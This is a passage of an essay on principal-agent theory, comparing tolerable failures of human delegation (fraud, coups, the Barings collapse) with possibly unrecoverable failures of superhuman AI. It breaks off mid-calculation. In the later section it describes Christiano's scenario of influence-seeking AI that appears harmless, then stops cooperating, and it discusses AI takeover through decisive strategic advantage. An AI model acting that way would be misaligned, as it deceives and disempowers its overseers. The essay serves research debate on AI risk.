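# Tolerable failures of human delegation and unrecoverable failures of superhuman AI

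## The comparison between human agents and superhuman AI

The owner of a small company cannot read a balance sheet, so she hires an accountant who can. Economists call her the principal, the person who hands over a task, and the accountant her agent, the person who carries it out with knowledge or abilities she lacks. She usually benefits, because her books are in order and her tax bill falls. But she also takes on a new risk, because checking his work requires the same knowledge she hired him for. He might bill for hours he never worked or move money into his own account, and the figures would look the same to her.

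Patients rely on surgeons who are more skilled than they are, and shareholders rely on managers in the same way. People in AI safety disagree about whether this long experience is any guide to delegating to AI systems more capable than every human. Some find it reassuring, since people clearly benefit from delegating to agents more capable than themselves. Others answer that human delegation is tolerable only because other people survive its failures and repair the damage, and that a failure of a sufficiently capable AI might leave nobody able to do so.

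*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) provides the standard way to measure the cost of delegation. It adds together what the principal spends on monitoring (such as hiring an outside auditor), what the agent spends on bonding (guarantees of good conduct, such as insurance that repays the client after a theft), and the "residual loss", the value still lost because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would serve the principal best. The sum is the agency loss, the total the principal loses because the agent's interests differ from hers and she cannot fully observe his conduct. Jensen and Meckling thought it generally impossible to reduce this sum to zero, and they did not treat a positive sum as a sign of inefficiency. For example, an owner who loses $3,000 a year to an accountant who saves her $20,000 is still better off than if she did the books herself.

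An agent can fail its principal without being dishonest. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) stresses that conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. A devoted accountant can file the wrong return because the owner never mentioned her second property. If she could see and understand every entry a greedy accountant made, she could easily bind him by contract. AI agents can also fail the way the devoted accountant does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists sources of divergence that include objectives the principal cannot write down completely and information that only the agent receives.

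In this debate, superhuman AI means AI more capable than the best humans at nearly all tasks that matter for gaining and keeping power. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described checkers programs that could outplay their programmer after ten to twenty hours of play, but these were not superhuman in this sense because skill at checkers does not confer power. The definition focuses on power because that is what people are worried about. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo places the danger in AIs that surpass people at the kinds of tasks people rely on to keep control of the world, such as coordinating complex societies and deploying advanced technology.

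### The reassuring argument

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has repeatedly argued that people will stay in charge of AI. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he compared future AI to a staff of diligent research assistants. They may be better than scientists at solving individual problems, but "we will still be their boss". He likened the scientist's role to that of a doctoral adviser, who sets a direction and whose student sometimes returns with an idea the adviser never had. He gave a reason to expect this arrangement to hold in a social media post he wrote while at Meta. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he argued that the drive to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence, that the smartest person in a company does not automatically run it, and that engineers will design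 AI without the drive.

Leaving aside the part about design, the argument is that greater capability alone need not mean loss of control, because less capable principals get good results from more capable agents every day.

A fair amount of evidence supports the comparison. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, has publicly expressed concern about the lack of examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. In *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, Bowkis (2025) responds that people have some control over nation states, which can do things no individual can. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives more cases in which greater intelligence brings little power over others ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term potential): elephants do not rule gnats,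 and people with an IQ of 130 earn only roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. To the objection that humans are too alike for such comparisons to mean much, AI Impacts responds that about 2,000 chess rating points separate the best human players from the worst, while an amateur is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above random play. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson adds that research on agency has not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, other things equal.

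These cases show that being more capable does not imply being in charge. But elephants want nothing that gnats could withhold, and a high IQ does not give a person an army, so the cases are weaker evidence about an agent whose advantage lies in the very abilities needed to win and keep power.

The argument also leaves out that, in the successful human cases, the person delegating is protected mostly by other people. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher quoted in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it, with no adult allies to help him. He learns little from interviews, work trials and references, because an applicant who means to rob him can do as well in all of them as one who means to serve him. The owner of the small company knows no more about bookkeeping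 than the child knows about management, but she has rival accountants, a bank, a tax office and a court to protect her.

### The reply in five premises

The opposing case grants the everyday facts and asks what makes them acceptable. It has five premises, the last of which follows from the others:

- (P1) Weaker principals often do well with more capable human agents.
- (P2) The record of human delegation nevertheless contains steady failures.
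- (P3) That record is acceptable because each failure is bounded and someone remains able to notice and correct it.
- (P4) One failure of superhuman AI could leave nobody able to correct it.
- (P5) So a good average in delegation does not settle whether delegating to superhuman AI is acceptable.

Accepting P1 means accepting the evidence for the reassuring argument. Hardly anyone disputes P2 either. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that "negligence and profusion" must always prevail, more or less, among the directors of joint-stock companies, and Jensen and Meckling used this passage as the epigraph to their paper. Boy kings have also lost their thrones to their own protectors. *And the AI would have got away with it too if* gives the example of Edward V of England.

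The argument depends mostly on P3. Suppose the accountant does steal. A payment bounces, the owner hires a second accountant to reconstruct the books, and a court orders the thief to repay what is left. Even if the company fails, its customers buy elsewhere and other owners start to insist on two signatures. The theft ruins one business but leaves everyone else able to respond. Much the same holds for Wiener's example of a dangerous subordinate, the clever Greek slave who, Wiener supposed, must often have dominated a duller Roman master. Such a slave might run the household, but the city's laws and soldiers were on the master's side.

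Economists tend to assume that an organisation sets its own decision boundaries and can revise them through incentives, monitoring and internal controls. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in organisational decisions, finds this premise in the main theories of delegation. One of those theories, by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, also suggests how the premise could fail. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. An owner who may dismiss her accountant at any time, but has no way to find out that she should, has only formal authority. Some of the usual instruments also weaken with AI agents. Incentive pay, the standard remedy for wayward managers, does not work on an artificial agent, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, which also describes a trade-off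 in how much such an agent may do unsupervised: wider permissions save the principal reviewing time but increase the number of actions that can go wrong.

One objection to P3 is that people accept delegation because its gains exceed its losses, whether or not anyone can repair the damage. This is probably true for small losses, but it is harder to believe for large ones, because societies spend heavily on auditors, courts and elections to catch failures and undo them.

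The real disagreement is over P4, which requires that some AI, or some set of AIs, be able to disempower humanity if it tried. This ability is known as a decisive strategic advantage, and an AI would not have it merely by being cleverer than any one person. AI Impacts points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. It argues that the answer depends on the AI systems' total capability. Systems that together amount to slightly more than one von Neumann probably could not take over the world, whereas systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. P4 is about systems towards the upper end of that range, not about how soon anyone will build them.

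The most awkward objection to P4 is the comparison with corporations. AI Impacts rewrote the usual case for AI catastrophe with "corporation" in place of "AI" and found that most of it still fitted. Corporations pursue goals that diverge from human welfare and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end humanity. AI Impacts allows that there may be good reasons for the difference, for instance that corporations consist of people and so others can rein them in to some extent, but insists that the argument about AI has to include those reasons. P3 and P4 do include one, which is that when a corporation misbehaves, governments, competitors and its own employees are still there and able to act. The two sides disagree about whether the same would be true of superhuman AI, and the history of corporations cannot settle this because no corporation has ever been more capable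 than the rest of society combined.

A modest form of P5 then follows. An average summarises past failures, and if people tolerated those failures because somebody could correct them, the average gives no information about failures that nobody could correct. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives a related reason for caution. A principal who must commit herself before she knows which problems will come up can rationally delegate to an imperfect agent, provided it does well enough on the likely ones. But an agent with greater reach meets different problems. For example, an able accountant with authority over an owner's funds might have to decide whether to route money through a foreign subsidiary, a decision the owner would never face if she kept her own books. The principal therefore has to compare her own expected results on the problems she would face by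 herself (distributed as μ_self, in the paper's notation) with the agent's expected results on the problems it would face (distributed as μ_delegate). The comparison can also favour delegation, since a somewhat misaligned agent may have access to much better opportunities than the principal could find herself.

### How often, how much, and what anyone learns

Arguments about delegation often conflate three questions: how often control fails, how much damage a failure does, and whether anyone can learn from it afterwards. Suppose one accountant overbills his client by $1,000 every year. Another is usually honest but has a 1 in 500 chance each year of taking $500,000, which is all the company has. The average annual loss is $1,000 in both cases, but the second accountant's failures are much rarer and larger. Now suppose a third accountant also takes $1,000 every year, through entries that no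 auditor could detect. His thefts are as frequent and as large as the first accountant's overbilling. A client who spots the overbilling can change the contract, but the third accountant's client can't discover the theft and so keeps losing money.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew similar distinctions for risks in general in *Existential Risks*. He measured a risk by its probability, its scope (how many people it threatens) and its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them), with scope and intensity together making up the harm. He called a risk "endurable" if its victims can recover or cope, and "terminal" if it would annihilate them or cripple them irreversibly. He treated learning separately, writing that trial and error cannot work for a risk that is both global and terminal because there would be no later occasion to apply the lesson. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin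 and Osindero, 2026) makes a comparable distinction for present-day AI agents, at a much smaller scale, by listing a task's criticality (how severe the consequences of failure are) separately from its reversibility. For example, sending an email to someone outside the company is irreversible, but the consequences are usually trivial.

Learning also depends on timing. Wiener imagined an automatic bottle factory, set to maximise output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The next manufacturer can still learn from his mistake. Wiener feared more broadly that machines would act faster than people could understand them, so even sound criticism would come too late to prevent the damage.

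The two sides address different questions. LeCun's example of a staff member who has no wish to dominate is about how often control would fail. If engineers can reliably build such a system, failures will be rare, and that would matter a great deal. But the example doesn't show how much harm a failure would do if they got one wrong. P4 concerns how harmful a failure would be and whether it could be corrected, not how often failures would happen.

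The reply therefore does not show that failure is likely. "Could" in P4 means only that the outcome is possible given what people now know, and someone who puts the chance of losing control of superhuman AI at one in ten thousand can accept all five premises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, cautions that experts' views on the likelihood of such scenarios vary widely. AI Impacts ends its list of counterarguments by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but sees no route to the conclusion that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely. P5 also does not imply that people should never delegate to superhuman AI. The benefits might be large enough to justify some risk, but the case for taking it would need evidence about AI systems and about people's ability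 to correct them, and the good conduct of most accountants is not evidence of either kind.

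## How often human delegation fails, and why societies bear it

Figures on workplace fraud, coups and rogue trading leave little doubt that human delegation fails steadily (P2). They also support the claim that these failures are acceptable because they are bounded and correctable (P3), although correction is often slow and victims rarely get back what they lost.

### Fraud at work

The largest collection of fraud cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases, from 143 countries and territories, in which people enriched themselves by misusing their employer's resources. The median loss was $104,000, and a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

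The association surveyed certified examiners online between July and September 2025. Each examiner described the largest workplace fraud they had investigated since January 2024, as long as the investigation was complete and they were reasonably sure who was responsible. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable. Asking for only the largest case raises the figures, since about 29% of respondents had investigated more than 20 frauds in the previous two years and their smaller cases are missing. The survey also omits undiscovered frauds, and it cannot provide a rate of fraud per employee because it did not count employees who stole nothing.

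The association's best-known figure, that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year, is the examiners' opinion, not a measurement. They may well overestimate, since they work where somebody already suspects fraud. The association then applied the 5% to gross world product, about $111 trillion in 2024, to get more than $5.5 trillion a year. But gross world product measures the value that economies add, not the revenue of all organisations. The losses in the 2,402 cases come to about $3.4 billion, less than a thousandth of the global estimate. The 5% is best read as evidence that fraud examiners think fraud is common and expensive.

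The mean loss, $1,457,000, is 14 times the median because a few cases are enormous. A quarter of the cases cost $22,000 or less, half cost $104,000 or less, and three quarters cost $600,000 or less. Even if every case cost the maximum for its quarter, the cheapest three quarters would contribute only ($22,000 + $104,000 + $600,000) / 4 = $181,500 to the mean. The costliest quarter therefore accounts for at least 87% of the money lost. The true share is probably higher, because the association reduced the largest 2.5% of losses to the 97.5th percentile before it calculated the mean.

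The size of a typical fraud is therefore a poor guide to the total harm. An owner who planned only for the $104,000 theft would be prepared for most frauds, but not for the larger ones that cause most of the losses.

Frauds by people with more authority also tend to cause larger losses. The median fraud by an ordinary employee cost $50,000, while the median fraud by an owner or executive cost $475,000. Groups of three or more took a median of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for a person acting alone. The association's figures don't come from an experiment, and executives may simply work in places with more to steal. But the pattern fits the obvious explanation that people with wider powers can take more and can override the checks that would catch somebody else.

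How these frauds were detected and punished bears on P3. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees, and almost a third from customers and vendors. Detection thus depended heavily on bystanders who noticed something and had somebody to tell. Employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators and referred 54% of the cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction.

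ACFE found that 56% of the victim organisations recovered none of their money and only 15% recovered all of it, but 80% changed their controls afterwards. The median fraud now lasts 12 months, down from 18 months in the 2016 edition, which may mean that organisations have become better at catching it. These figures support P3 if correcting a failure means stopping the thief, replacing him and making the next theft harder, but they would count against it if correcting a failure meant undoing it.

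The collection includes only frauds that somebody detected, so it is no evidence that all frauds come to light. Some employees have presumably stolen for decades and retired without being caught.

### Coups

A state that keeps an army gives weapons to people who could use them against the government. Political scientists have counted how often armies do this, and their counts vary with how they define a coup.

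The broadest count of coups is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois. It lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that the authorities stopped before anyone acted. Of the 880 coups attempted, 54% succeeded. The project includes only organised, irregular efforts that pose a credible threat to remove a national government's executive or displace the authority of one of its highest branches.

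This definition covers disloyal soldiers, plotters from outside the government, and "auto-coups", in which a leader already in office seizes the powers of parliament or the courts. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) classified the storming of the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 as both an attempted auto-coup and an attempted coup by dissidents. An auto-coup is a betrayal by an agent, since the president works for the voters, but a coup by outsiders usually isn't, because nobody had delegated anything to them.

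*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, by Powell and Thyne, uses a narrower definition that is closer to the question of delegation. Powell and Thyne counted illegal and overt attempts by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, and they called an attempt successful if its perpetrators held power for at least seven days. They excluded auto-coups, and they also excluded plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. From 14 earlier datasets with 2,141 possible events, they identified 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

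By 2023 the updated version of this dataset contained 491 coup attempts, 245 of them successful. The same period covered somewhat more than 12,000 country-years, where a country-year is one country observed for one year. That is about four attempts and two successes per 100 country-years, so a country with average risk could expect about two attempts in 50 years, one of them successful.

The risk of a coup varies widely between countries. Bolivia had 23 attempts between 1950 and 1984, or about two every three years, while Mexico had none under the authoritarian governments that ruled it for most of the twentieth century. Powell and Thyne found that attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and became much rarer afterwards, although 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded. Plotters who fail risk prison or death, so they mostly act when they think they can win. The success rate of about half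 therefore doesn't measure the chance that any given group of officers could seize power.

The totals are also less settled than they look. The version of the Cline data released in early February 2026 had 67 more events than the previous one, but Cline Center researchers found 47 of them by going through another dataset. Only 20 came from the regular annual search for new coups. Most of the increase therefore reflects a wider search rather than a rise in coups.

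The Cline count ends in early 2026, before soldiers in Niger attempted another coup on August 29. Powell and Thyne have provisionally added the attempt to their data and expect to revise the whole dataset substantially. Niger illustrates how delegation can fail repeatedly in one place. In 2023, General Abdourahamane Tchiani overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, whose guard he commanded. Tchiani said that the government had failed to contain a jihadist insurgency. The coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou reports in *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026) that security has since worsened and that Tchiani has dissolved the political parties and extended his rule until at least 2030. In the August attempt, some of his troops, including soldiers from the front line, fought loyal forces in the capital for several hours and lost.

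Most countries keep armies despite this record because they consider having no army more dangerous. A country can choose to go without one, as Costa Rica has since it abolished its army in 1948.

### Barings and later rogue traders

The collapse of Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, is a single failure documented in more detail than those in fraud surveys and coup counts. The official inquiry published its findings in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), which Kenneth Clarke, the British finance minister, summarised in a statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1995).

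Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings' futures business in Singapore in 1992. The bank had authorised him to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying a contract on one and selling it on the other, which carries little risk because the two positions cancel out. Leeson instead made one-sided bets. By early 1995 he stood to gain if Japanese shares rose without large swings, and if Japanese government bonds fell. From mid-January shares dropped, at times sharply, and bonds rose.

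He could hide the losses because he also ran the back office, which records and settles trades. He put them in an account numbered 88888 and, as The Herald reported, hid the account from London and sent falsified reports there. Head office kept sending him cash. Its managers thought they were lending more than £300 million to clients, and they did not ask why those clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors recommended taking the back office away from him, but Barings did not.

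The size of the loss depended on how long he went undetected. It passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. The group had about £350 million in capital, so it might have survived if someone had discovered the loss then. Two months later the loss was £827 million. Closing his positions brought it to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which adds that a quarter of the gross losses came on a single day. Monthly or even weekly reports would have done little to limit that day's losses.

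Barings collapsed, and its investors lost money. Gordon Brown, speaking for the opposition, said that pensioners had lost their savings. The Dutch group ING bought the business for £1, which Clarke said averted far greater losses. The government spent no public money on a rescue. The responsible managers left the bank, and the Bank of England's senior supervisor for Barings resigned. Leeson went to prison in Singapore. The inquiry made 17 recommendations to the Bank of England, which accepted them all.

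Other banks could have learned from this, but rogue trading continued. In 2008 Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on trades by Jérôme Kerviel, who knew the bank's controls from an earlier job in the department that processed trades. In 2011 UBS lost about $2.3 billion on trades by Kweku Adoboli. Both men recorded fictitious trades that seemed to cancel out their real bets. Their losses were larger than Leeson's, but both banks were much larger than Barings and survived. Shareholders bore most of the cost, and both traders went to prison.

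All three cases fit P3, but detection did little to limit the harm at Barings. Auditors in two cities and regulators in several countries missed the losses until they exceeded the bank's capital. Safeguards outside the bank limited the harm after those inside it failed. Barings was one bank among many, a buyer was willing to take it over, and a government was able to investigate.

### Why the best rate is not zero

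A well-run organisation usually shouldn't aim for no fraud at all. Jensen and Meckling divide agency cost into monitoring the agent, bonding him, and the residual loss. Spending on monitoring and bonding reduces the residual loss, but the principal pays for all three. Once the cheap and effective checks are in place, each further one tends to cost more and catch less.

Gary Becker made a similar argument about crime in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He proposed that a society should minimise the total

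L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b·p·f·O

Here O is the number of offences and D(O) is the harm they do minus what the offenders gain. C is the cost of police and courts, which rises with p, the chance that an offender is convicted. The last term is the cost of punishment, where f is its severity and b is the cost to society per unit of punishment. For fines, b is close to zero because somebody else receives the money, while for prison it is above one. Becker concluded that a society has to decide how many offences to permit, and that the best policy generally tolerates some crime because catching every offender would cost more than the remaining offences do.

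A small example shows how the trade-off works. Suppose a company would lose $5 million a year to fraud if it had no checks, and that each $1 million spent on checks removes about 63% of whatever fraud remains. If it spends s million dollars, its expected fraud is 5e^(-s) million dollars, and its total cost is

T(s) = s + 5e^(-s)

The cost is lowest where the derivative, 1 − 5e^(-s), equals zero. This gives e^(-s) = 1/5, so s = ln 5, or about 1.61.

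| Spending on checks ($ millions) | Expected fraud ($ millions) | Total cost ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 1.84 | 2.84 |
| 1.61 | 1.00 | 2.61 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 5.03 |

The company still expects to lose $1 million a year to fraud when the combined cost of checks and fraud is lowest. Below that level of spending on checks, an extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of fraud. At $3 million, an extra dollar prevents only about 25 cents. Spending $5 million would almost eliminate fraud, but the total cost would be slightly higher than with no checks.

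The remaining $1 million corresponds to the tolerable failure rate, the frequency of betrayals or errors at which delegating is still worth more than either not delegating or preventing further failures. More checks would cost the company more than they saved, but it should hire these employees only if doing so is worth more than the $2.61 million that fraud and checks cost together.

The size of the possible loss strongly affects this rate. In the earlier example, the accountant saves the owner $20,000 a year compared with doing the books herself. If the most he could steal were the median of $104,000, she would come out ahead on average by keeping him as long as the yearly chance of theft stayed below about 19%. If he could steal the mean of $1,457,000, the limit would be about 1.4%.

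The company's formula behaves in the same way. If a single theft could take D million dollars, and spending s million on checks lowers its yearly probability to e^(-s), the cheapest policy is to spend ln D million and accept a probability of 1/D. That probability is one in five when $5 million is at stake and one in 5,000 when $5 billion is at stake. The company with $5 billion at stake needs to spend only $8.5 million on checks, which seems encouraging for anyone who wants to delegate more.

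But that result assumes that each extra million the company spends works as well as the one before. Clarke told Parliament that no regulatory system can guarantee against a bank failure, especially where traders set out to deceive and management controls are inadequate. Suppose that checks can never push the yearly chance of theft below one in 1,000. With $5 million at stake, the remaining risk costs $5,000 a year on average, and nobody would worry about it. With $5 billion at stake, it costs $5 million a year on average. Since further checks can't reduce that risk, the company can only put less at stake or accept it.

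The objection that gains need only exceed losses is right about this formula, which has no term for repair, but the formula is a sensible guide only because of facts about the company that it leaves out. The number 5 sets a limit on losses from fraud. Comparing yearly averages makes sense only if the company will still exist next year to collect the savings. And to know that $1 million of checks removes 63% of fraud, somebody must have watched frauds happen, survived them and compared the results.

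### What makes the failures bearable

The cases suggest five conditions that let people treat a positive rate of betrayal as a cost of doing business:

- The loss has a limit. A bookkeeper can take no more than the company owns or can borrow, and most fraud takes far less than that.
- Many separate principals delegate to many separate agents. When Leeson brought down Barings, other banks went on trading, and one of them could buy what was left.
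- Somebody detects the failure while there is still time to act on it. In the fraud cases this was most often a colleague, a customer or a vendor.
- Insurance and bankruptcy spread the loss. Insurance divides it among many policyholders, and bankruptcy lets a failed company's creditors share what is left and its owners start again.
- Courts outlast the crime. The thief may ruin his employer, but he doesn't ruin the judge.

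Insurance depends on failures being independent. Suppose 10,000 companies each independently face a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million to a dishonest accountant. Their insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and in most years the number will fall between 80 and 120. If each company pays $12,000, the premiums will cover the claims in about 98 years out of 100. Now suppose that all 10,000 companies use the same accountant, who has a 1% chance of robbing them all in the same year. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer now has no claims in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year it owes $10 billion and has collected $120 million. Pooling risk gives almost no protection against a correlated failure like this, in which many agents or many jobs go wrong together because they share a cause.

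Even ordinary fraud does not always meet the conditions. ACFE found the highest median loss, $126,000, in organisations with fewer than 100 employees, which are often the least able to absorb it. Victims now refer 54% of cases to law enforcement, down from 69% in the 2008 edition. Among those who did not refer a case, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. Keeping quiet may protect a victim's reputation, but it leaves the thief's next employer unaware of the fraud.

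Coups meet the conditions least well, because a general who seizes power takes command of the police, who could still arrest a dishonest accountant. On November 26, 2025, soldiers in Guinea-Bissau took over the government and stopped the announcement of election results. According to allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026), their leader, General Horta N'tam, promised to return power to civilians after a one-year transition. A year later the military was still in charge and had begun repressing the political parties. Foreign governments and courts remained outside his control, but the country's voters could not dismiss him, sue him or choose somebody else.

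## What the economics of delegation says about more capable agents

Counts of frauds and coups show how often delegation fails, but not whether more capable agents make the failures worse. Economists have modeled delegation mathematically since the 1970s, and in 2019 Robin Hanson argued that their work gives little reason to think that they do. His critics replied that the models leave out whatever would make superhuman AI dangerous.

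### Hanson's argument

Much of the dispute concerns agency rent, the amount an agent gains beyond the pay needed to hire it because the principal can't see or check everything. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) use an example to show where this rent comes from. The owner of a gold mine can't see how hard her miner works, only whether he finds gold, which brings in $2,000, or has a poor season, which brings in $500. Hard work raises his chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage he has no reason to work hard, so she pays him nothing and expects $1,000. If she offers a $100 bonus for gold, he works hard and she expects about $1,433 after paying him.

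If the miner must be paid at least $33 to make hard work worth his while, the smallest bonus that will get him to work hard is $100. An owner who could watch him would pay him $33. This owner can't watch him and pays about $67 on average, and the difference is the miner's agency rent.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson finds it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If every figure in the example were ten times as large, the miner's rent would be $333, but the owner would make $14,333. Hanson likewise expects people to lose more to agency failures as AI becomes more capable, but also to gain more. They would end up worse off only if the losses grew much faster than the gains, and he knows of nothing in the literature that suggests they would.

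He adds that economists usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, and still tend to find modest rents and losses. The miner makes no mistakes, so a smarter miner could not gain more from the same contract. The owner keeps about 96% of the expected revenue.

Hanson also imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers. He suspects that more capable ministers would leave the child better off on average. This seems reasonable, since a less capable treasurer can also steal and will manage the treasury badly. Hanson allows that AI might be a special case, but he puts the burden of argument on those who say it differs radically from the cases economists have studied (Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers containing the term "principal-agent").

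### The scenario he was answering

Hanson was responding to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a catastrophe in two parts. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at pursuing goals they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than at pursuing the goals they care about, such as less crime. For a while people notice the difference and correct it. Eventually the systems become too complex for human reasoning to correct, and people gradually lose influence over where society is going, even as many get richer.

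The second part concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training because that is a good way to gain influence. Once in use, it would make itself helpful and look harmless. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that this would happen by default. He feared that the world would eventually become unable to recover from a correlated failure of its automated systems, and that influence-seeking systems would then have no further reason to cooperate. He expected an unrecoverable failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible.

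Hanson took this to mean that agency rents and losses would grow until people were far worse off than before. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, found that reading reasonable. But when they asked Christiano, he said his scenario requires only ordinary rents, which would enrich AI systems as a group and so give humanity a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People's share of influence over the future would still shrink, and a conflict could also leave them worse off in absolute terms.

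Agency rent does not measure what an agent later does with its gains. Carlier and Davidson point out that if an agent buys a gun with its earnings and shoots the principal, the shooting doesn't count as part of the rent. Modest rents are therefore compatible with Christiano's scenario, although a finding that AI systems would earn no rents would weaken it considerably.

Nobody knows how large the rents would be, though they tend to be higher when tasks are complex and hard to monitor. Competition lowers them, and AI systems might face a lot of it, since copying a program is much easier than training another worker. Hanson also points out that most of the wealth AI produces could go to its owners, just as slave owners took most of what their slaves earned above subsistence.

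### What the models leave out

The miner has only two options, working hard or slacking. Suppose he could also forge the deed and sell the mine for $50,000. Unless the owner thought of this and locked the deed away, he would lose the mine despite offering the same $100 bonus.

Carlier and Davidson found that the vast majority of models assume a principal who knows every action open to the agent. This matters for Hanson's argument because a rational principal who knows all the options and their odds will delegate only if she expects to do at least as well as she would without the agent. In a model with those assumptions, delegation can't make her worse off on average, however clever the agent is.

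Many AI accident scenarios involve an option that nobody thought of. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. It develops a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that this kind of mistake would be easy to model. He suggested that economists neglect such models because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions, and he warned against reading the literature as proof that these outcomes cannot happen.

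Hanson was not persuaded. He replied that real principals are unaware of many things, and that economists would have had good reason to model this if it explained a large share of real agency failures. He added that a model can be useful even when its conclusion follows directly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand. Carlier and Davidson agreed that AI accident scenarios involve unawareness on a very different scale from human cases, and that this counts somewhat against the scenarios. But they thought a sudden and massive gap in intelligence would naturally produce unawareness on that scale.

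Hanson is probably right about human agents. The owner of a mine may never have met a forger, but she has heard of forgery because other owners have lost their mines to it. Principals can learn from such cases roughly what the worst human agents do, but they can learn much less about an agent that can do things no human has ever done.

The models also rarely cover weaker principals. After an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a firm that profits from its customers' mistakes. The perfectly rational agents in Hanson's argument therefore nearly always face perfectly rational principals. The mine owner can work out exactly how the miner will respond to any bonus, whereas a child monarch could not predict a minister's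 behavior that well.

Hanson replied that models with less rational principals and perfectly rational agents do exist and show no huge increase in rents. When a reader asked which ones, he linked to three papers, but the reader reported that the principal in all three was at least as rational as the agent. Carlier and Davidson did not explain how they searched, so they may have missed some papers. Still, Hanson's point that research has not found smarter agents to be more troublesome is weak evidence if hardly anyone has looked.

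Carlier and Davidson also call the models brittle, because small changes in the assumptions can change the results. They quote a standard textbook, *Contract Theory*, which states that economists have found very few general results about the best form of contract. Hanson dismissed this as a complaint that critics could make about any theory in any field. He has a point, but his own list of what makes delegation harder is a bigger problem for his view. It includes agents who hide relevant information and actions from everyone else, are unusual, or can easily coordinate. A superhuman AI running as many copies could well fit all three. The literature gives some reason to expect larger losses from such a system even if intelligence by itself makes no difference.

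They also disagreed about the child monarch. Christiano replied that the child is worse off when a neighboring king acquires much smarter advisers, because the child must then hand more and more decisions to his own advisers to keep up. Others brought up young rulers like Edward V, whose protector deposed him. Hanson answered that a few examples do not show that smarter agents cause larger problems on average. A fair test would compare how often ministers deposed child rulers and adult ones, but nobody in the debate made that comparison.

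### Punishment when nobody is left to punish

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objected that Hanson's argument relies on contracts, and contracts need an enforcer. Most of the models do assume that a court will enforce whatever the parties agree to. A simple calculation shows how much their results depend on this assumption.

Suppose an agent would gain G by betraying his principal. With probability q somebody catches him, and he then loses the gain and suffers a penalty F. Otherwise he keeps G. If he cares only about his own average payoff, betrayal is worth (1 − q)G − qF to him, so the threat of punishment deters him when

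qF > (1 − q)G

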